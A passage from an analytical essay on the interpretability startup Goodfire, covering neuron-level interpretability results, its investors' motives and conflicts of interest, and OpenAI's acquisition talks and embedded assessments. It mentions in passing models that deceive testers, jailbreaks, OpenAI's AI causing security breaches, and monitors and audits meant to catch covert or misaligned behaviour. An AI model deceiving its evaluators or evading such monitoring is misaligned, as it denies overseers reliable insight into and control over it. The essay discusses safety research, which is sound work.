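These replies came before Goodfire published most of its data. In November 2026 Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations each time the model ran, its loss (error in predicting text) rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Another model could use the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy because the comparison is with random text. A more impressive result is that the descriptions could be used to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything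 in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A 2.9% increase in loss would make the pruned model about as good as one trained with a little over 40% less compute, based on an early OpenAI estimate that loss falls with roughly the 0.05th power of training compute. That is still far less damage than Bushnaq described for a sparse autoencoder at a single layer.

The 92% figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues excluded the model's "shared expert", a block of neurons that is active for every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included it and found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. The same study applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number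 rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models may therefore be harder to understand in full, even if each neuron is easier to read.

This supports a version of Hilton's complaint. There is no agreed way to measure what percentage of a model we understand, so his 0.01% is hard to test, but a good description of every neuron would still leave open how hundreds of thousands of them work together on one token. Potts's description of the work as a hunch looks less fair after the November paper. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, added some independent support later that month. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example,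 one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John.

It is less clear how accurate the descriptions are on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked Goodfire which texts it had used and suggested trying gibberish, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and attempts to get around its safety training. These tests matter more for safety than tests on ordinary text, because interpretability is partly meant to predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

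In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that steering a model with its neurons works about as well as steering with trained methods, though neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples. If these results hold up, the sparse autoencoders that Goodfire trained for Ember become much less valuable, because a customer could steer with neurons, which need no separate training, and monitor with probes.

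Goodfire would still have something to sell, because describing millions of neurons takes a lot of computing power and well-designed agents, and Silico already provides agents that run experiments on a customer's model. But competitors can also study the neurons of any open model, so Goodfire would have to compete on its tools and researchers. The researchers may be worth more to a buyer than the platform. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work when OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire.

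## Why the investors paid, and what Anthropic's stake signalled

### Menlo's argument

In Menlo Ventures' announcement, Deedy Das began his case for the investment with "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that the big advances in AI come from methods that exploit more computing power, not from building human knowledge into the system. Das added that models become more opaque as they get bigger and better. He expected them to end up everywhere, making decisions that affect everyone, and did not think people would accept "letting black boxes govern our lives". He compared this to flying in a plane without knowing how its autopilot behaves.

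But airline passengers trust autopilots without knowing how they work, because engineers understand them and regulators have tested them. The comparison supports a weaker claim, that somebody should be able to examine the model, and most customers have not insisted on even that. According to Fast Company, Google once held back generative models because it feared lawsuits over outputs it couldn't explain. It has since released them without solving the problem. Caproasia reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, which suggests that opacity isn't driving most buyers away.

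Das had a stronger case in law and finance, where he said some firms could not use models at all. Amodei gave the example of mortgages in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay he published a week after the round. The law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so they cannot use a model that nobody can explain, however accurate it is.

It is less clear that Goodfire's tools could have solved this in 2025. A lender must give a rejected applicant a reason, such as too little income for the size of the loan, and a list of active features doesn't provide one. The lender would also have to show that the stated reason caused the decision. Steering lets an engineer check this by turning a feature down and seeing whether the answer changes. But Goodfire had found that similar-looking features often had very different effects when it changed them, which makes them a poor basis for a legal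 explanation.

Das also oversold the technology when he wrote that Goodfire enabled a previously impossible kind of "brain surgery" on neural networks. Anthropic had already amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its own models, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Goodfire added a service that let outsiders make this kind of change to other companies' models.

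Das's best argument was the team. Ho had taken his last company past $10 million in annual recurring revenue, and Das called him and his researchers "the best team to solve this problem". They were at least the best team a venture investor could back, since investors could not buy a stake in Chris Olah's group at Anthropic or Neel Nanda's at DeepMind. This argument held up better than Menlo's case for the product. Ember's public interface closed within a year of the round, but the researchers were still attracting interest and much higher bids in late 2026.

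### Investors with shares in both companies

Das presented Anthropic's participation as "a show of conviction", but his own firm, Menlo, was a large shareholder in Anthropic. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) listed Menlo among Anthropic's private investors four months before the Goodfire round. Lightspeed, another Goodfire backer, had led Anthropic's $3.5 billion round in March 2025 and co-led the $13 billion round that Anthropic (2025) completed that September. Salesforce Ventures, also on Notice.co's list, joined Goodfire's Series B in 2026.

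These firms' Anthropic shares were probably worth far more than their Goodfire shares. At Anthropic's September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, 1% of the company was worth $1.83 billion, more than all of Goodfire at its Series B. An investor in both companies would gain if Goodfire succeeded as a business, but could gain much more if interpretability helped Anthropic sell Claude to banks and law firms.

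This means the support of Menlo, Lightspeed and Anthropic shouldn't count as three independent judgements. Of the three, Anthropic was best able to assess the science, and Menlo was using Anthropic's reputation to vouch for a deal that Menlo was leading. The endorsements may still have been sincere. Menlo and Lightspeed had both backed Goodfire at the seed stage, and as the lead investor Menlo must have risked much more on the Series A than Anthropic did.

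### Amodei's argument

In his statement for the announcement, Dario Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. In the essay, he was most worried about deception, because a deceptive model would behave well whenever its developers tested it. It is also hard to settle whether the danger is real. Nobody can catch a model in the middle of a deceptive thought, so some people find the theoretical arguments compelling and others find them laughable. Amodei was also concerned about misuse. Developers discover "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trying them. He hoped that looking inside a model would let them block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has.

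Amodei thought interpretability might not mature in time. He was willing to "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models, which he compared to an MRI scan. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, reliable interpretability would come three to nine years after the models for which it was most needed. Amodei hoped export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. That would still be less than the minimum gap of three years, so research had to speed up too. He set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

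The progress Amodei described was a long way from that. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. That would put the features found at 3% of the total or less. Anthropic had also run an exercise in which one team secretly gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the teams needed the tools.

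Amodei encouraged academics, neuroscientists and rival companies to work on interpretability, and mentioned in one sentence that Anthropic was "also investing in interpretability startups". He said Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that particularly value explanations. He wrote that competitors who disliked this idea should invest more in interpretability themselves.

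Das had described those same industries as Goodfire's market, which made Anthropic a possible competitor as well as an investor. Goodfire can't look inside Claude without Anthropic's permission, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. A bank that needed explanations might therefore have to choose between Claude, with whatever Anthropic could tell it, and an open model that Goodfire could examine.

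People at the two companies also had personal ties. In the essay, Amodei first thanked Tom McGrath, Goodfire's co-founder, for comments on drafts. The acknowledgement doesn't mention that Anthropic had just invested in McGrath's company. The investment was not secret, but someone who read only the essay would not have known that one of its reviewers stood to benefit from its advice.

### OpenAI's approach to Goodfire

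On 16 November 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. That summer OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale.

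The price OpenAI considered was at least four times Goodfire's valuation nine months earlier. That price is better evidence of Goodfire's quality than the praise the company received in 2025, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had no reason to make Anthropic's judgement look good. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure and might have paid more than Goodfire was worth to anyone else.

A sale would have put Menlo in an awkward position. It would have made a large profit on its Goodfire shares, but Anthropic's main rival would have gained one of the strongest interpretability teams, and Menlo had much more money in Anthropic. Das had joined Goodfire's board in 2025 and, as a director, was supposed to act in Goodfire's interests. Mowshowitz attributes the refusal to Goodfire's own reasoning and does not suggest that investors pushed for it. Still, Menlo's overlapping shareholdings matter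 more when a rival makes an offer than they did when Das was writing an announcement.

Goodfire did agree to work with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the same day as The Information's report, named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations whose staff would examine OpenAI's models from within the company. Depending on the assessment, they can access model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

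Goodfire has a different job from the other assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will use its platform to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, but was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

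That description seems right. A customer that wants to fix its models needs a contractor who will tell it everything, but public assessment depends on a willingness to publish bad news. Goodfire may do some of both jobs, but OpenAI put fixing models ahead of public assessment. The arrangement resembles the drift that Marius Hobbhahn had warned Ho about in 2023. Such work could make models safer without making outsiders much better able to judge them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme as a whole fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

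Anthropic's shares evidently did not prevent Goodfire from working closely with a direct competitor, unless Anthropic had the right to block the agreement and waived it. OpenAI was also willing to show unreleased work to a company that Anthropic partly owned. OpenAI's rules for the programme cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and a stake of half a percent or less was probably too small to worry it much. Goodfire had never promised exclusivity. When it announced the Series A, it said it planned projects with "frontier model developers", in the plural. It may have refused to sell itself to OpenAI partly because a sale would have made it exclusive to one lab.

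### What Anthropic could have wanted for $1 million

Anthropic may have invested to gain access to Goodfire's findings and people. Fast Company hinted at this when it wrote that Anthropic "may benefit from Goodfire's insights". Neither Goodfire nor Menlo disclosed what rights came with the shares. Investors with a commercial interest in a startup sometimes negotiate for regular reports, a non-voting observer at board meetings or early notice of a takeover bid, and Anthropic may have obtained similar rights.

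Anthropic's stake was small, so it probably didn't come with extensive rights. Even much larger investors may get little say in a company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its own public share sale, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by its "strategic business partners". Anthropic also had other ways to learn what Goodfire was doing. Goodfire published much of its research, Olah had worked with Nick Cammarata at OpenAI, and McGrath was reading Amodei's drafts. OpenAI later arranged for Goodfire's researchers to work inside OpenAI without buying Goodfire. If Anthropic wanted close access, a contract would have been a more direct way to get it.

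Publicity was a welcome side effect of the investment for Anthropic. Amodei's only reference to startups in the body of the essay doesn't name Goodfire, and I would expect a company seeking attention to say more. Anthropic still got attention from the deal. Fast Company's article named it before Menlo, which led the round, and The Information was still calling Goodfire "Anthropic-backed" 19 months later. But Goodfire probably gained more from the association, since Anthropic was already famous for its interpretability research.

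More plausibly, Anthropic wanted to encourage research outside the big labs. Amodei argued for that in the essay, and Goodfire's later work at OpenAI fits his appeal for other companies to put more resources into interpretability. An investor trying to keep the benefits to itself would have been unhappy with that work. The weakness of this explanation is that the money can't have made much difference. Goodfire would have had $49 million without it, and $1 million would probably have paid for only two or three experienced researchers for a year. If Anthropic helped, it was mainly by lending its name, which may have helped Goodfire recruit staff and attract other investors.

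Anthropic's $1 million investment was also an endorsement of interpretability research, though a weak one compared with the company's own work in the field. Amodei and his co-founders had made interpretability central to Anthropic from the start, and its in-house team was a far larger commitment. The investment was better evidence that Anthropic thought well of Goodfire, a company its researchers were well qualified to judge.

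Anthropic has since become less confident about the kind of research Amodei endorsed. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would focus less on explaining networks completely and more on safety work that could pay off within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms. It was having more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic was already running monitors based on them, but the team did not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

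Amodei's 2027 goal therefore looks doubtful, with about a year to go at most. Anthropic has retreated from full reverse-engineering, but it still thinks looking inside models is worthwhile. Goodfire is still pursuing a fuller explanation through its work on neurons, so Anthropic owns a small part of a company trying an approach that Anthropic's own team now gives less priority. That is useful, but Anthropic could hardly have planned it in April 2025, when Amodei was writing that the field might be on the verge of a breakthrough.

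It is unclear whether the Goodfire deal began a wider investment programme. Amodei wrote of "startups", in the plural, a week after Das had called Goodfire Anthropic's first direct investment, so he may have been thinking of further deals or counting companies in the Anthology Fund. The fund's investments are weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions because Menlo supplies the money. Acquisitions differ from both kinds of investment because they bring a startup's researchers into Anthropic instead of supporting work elsewhere.
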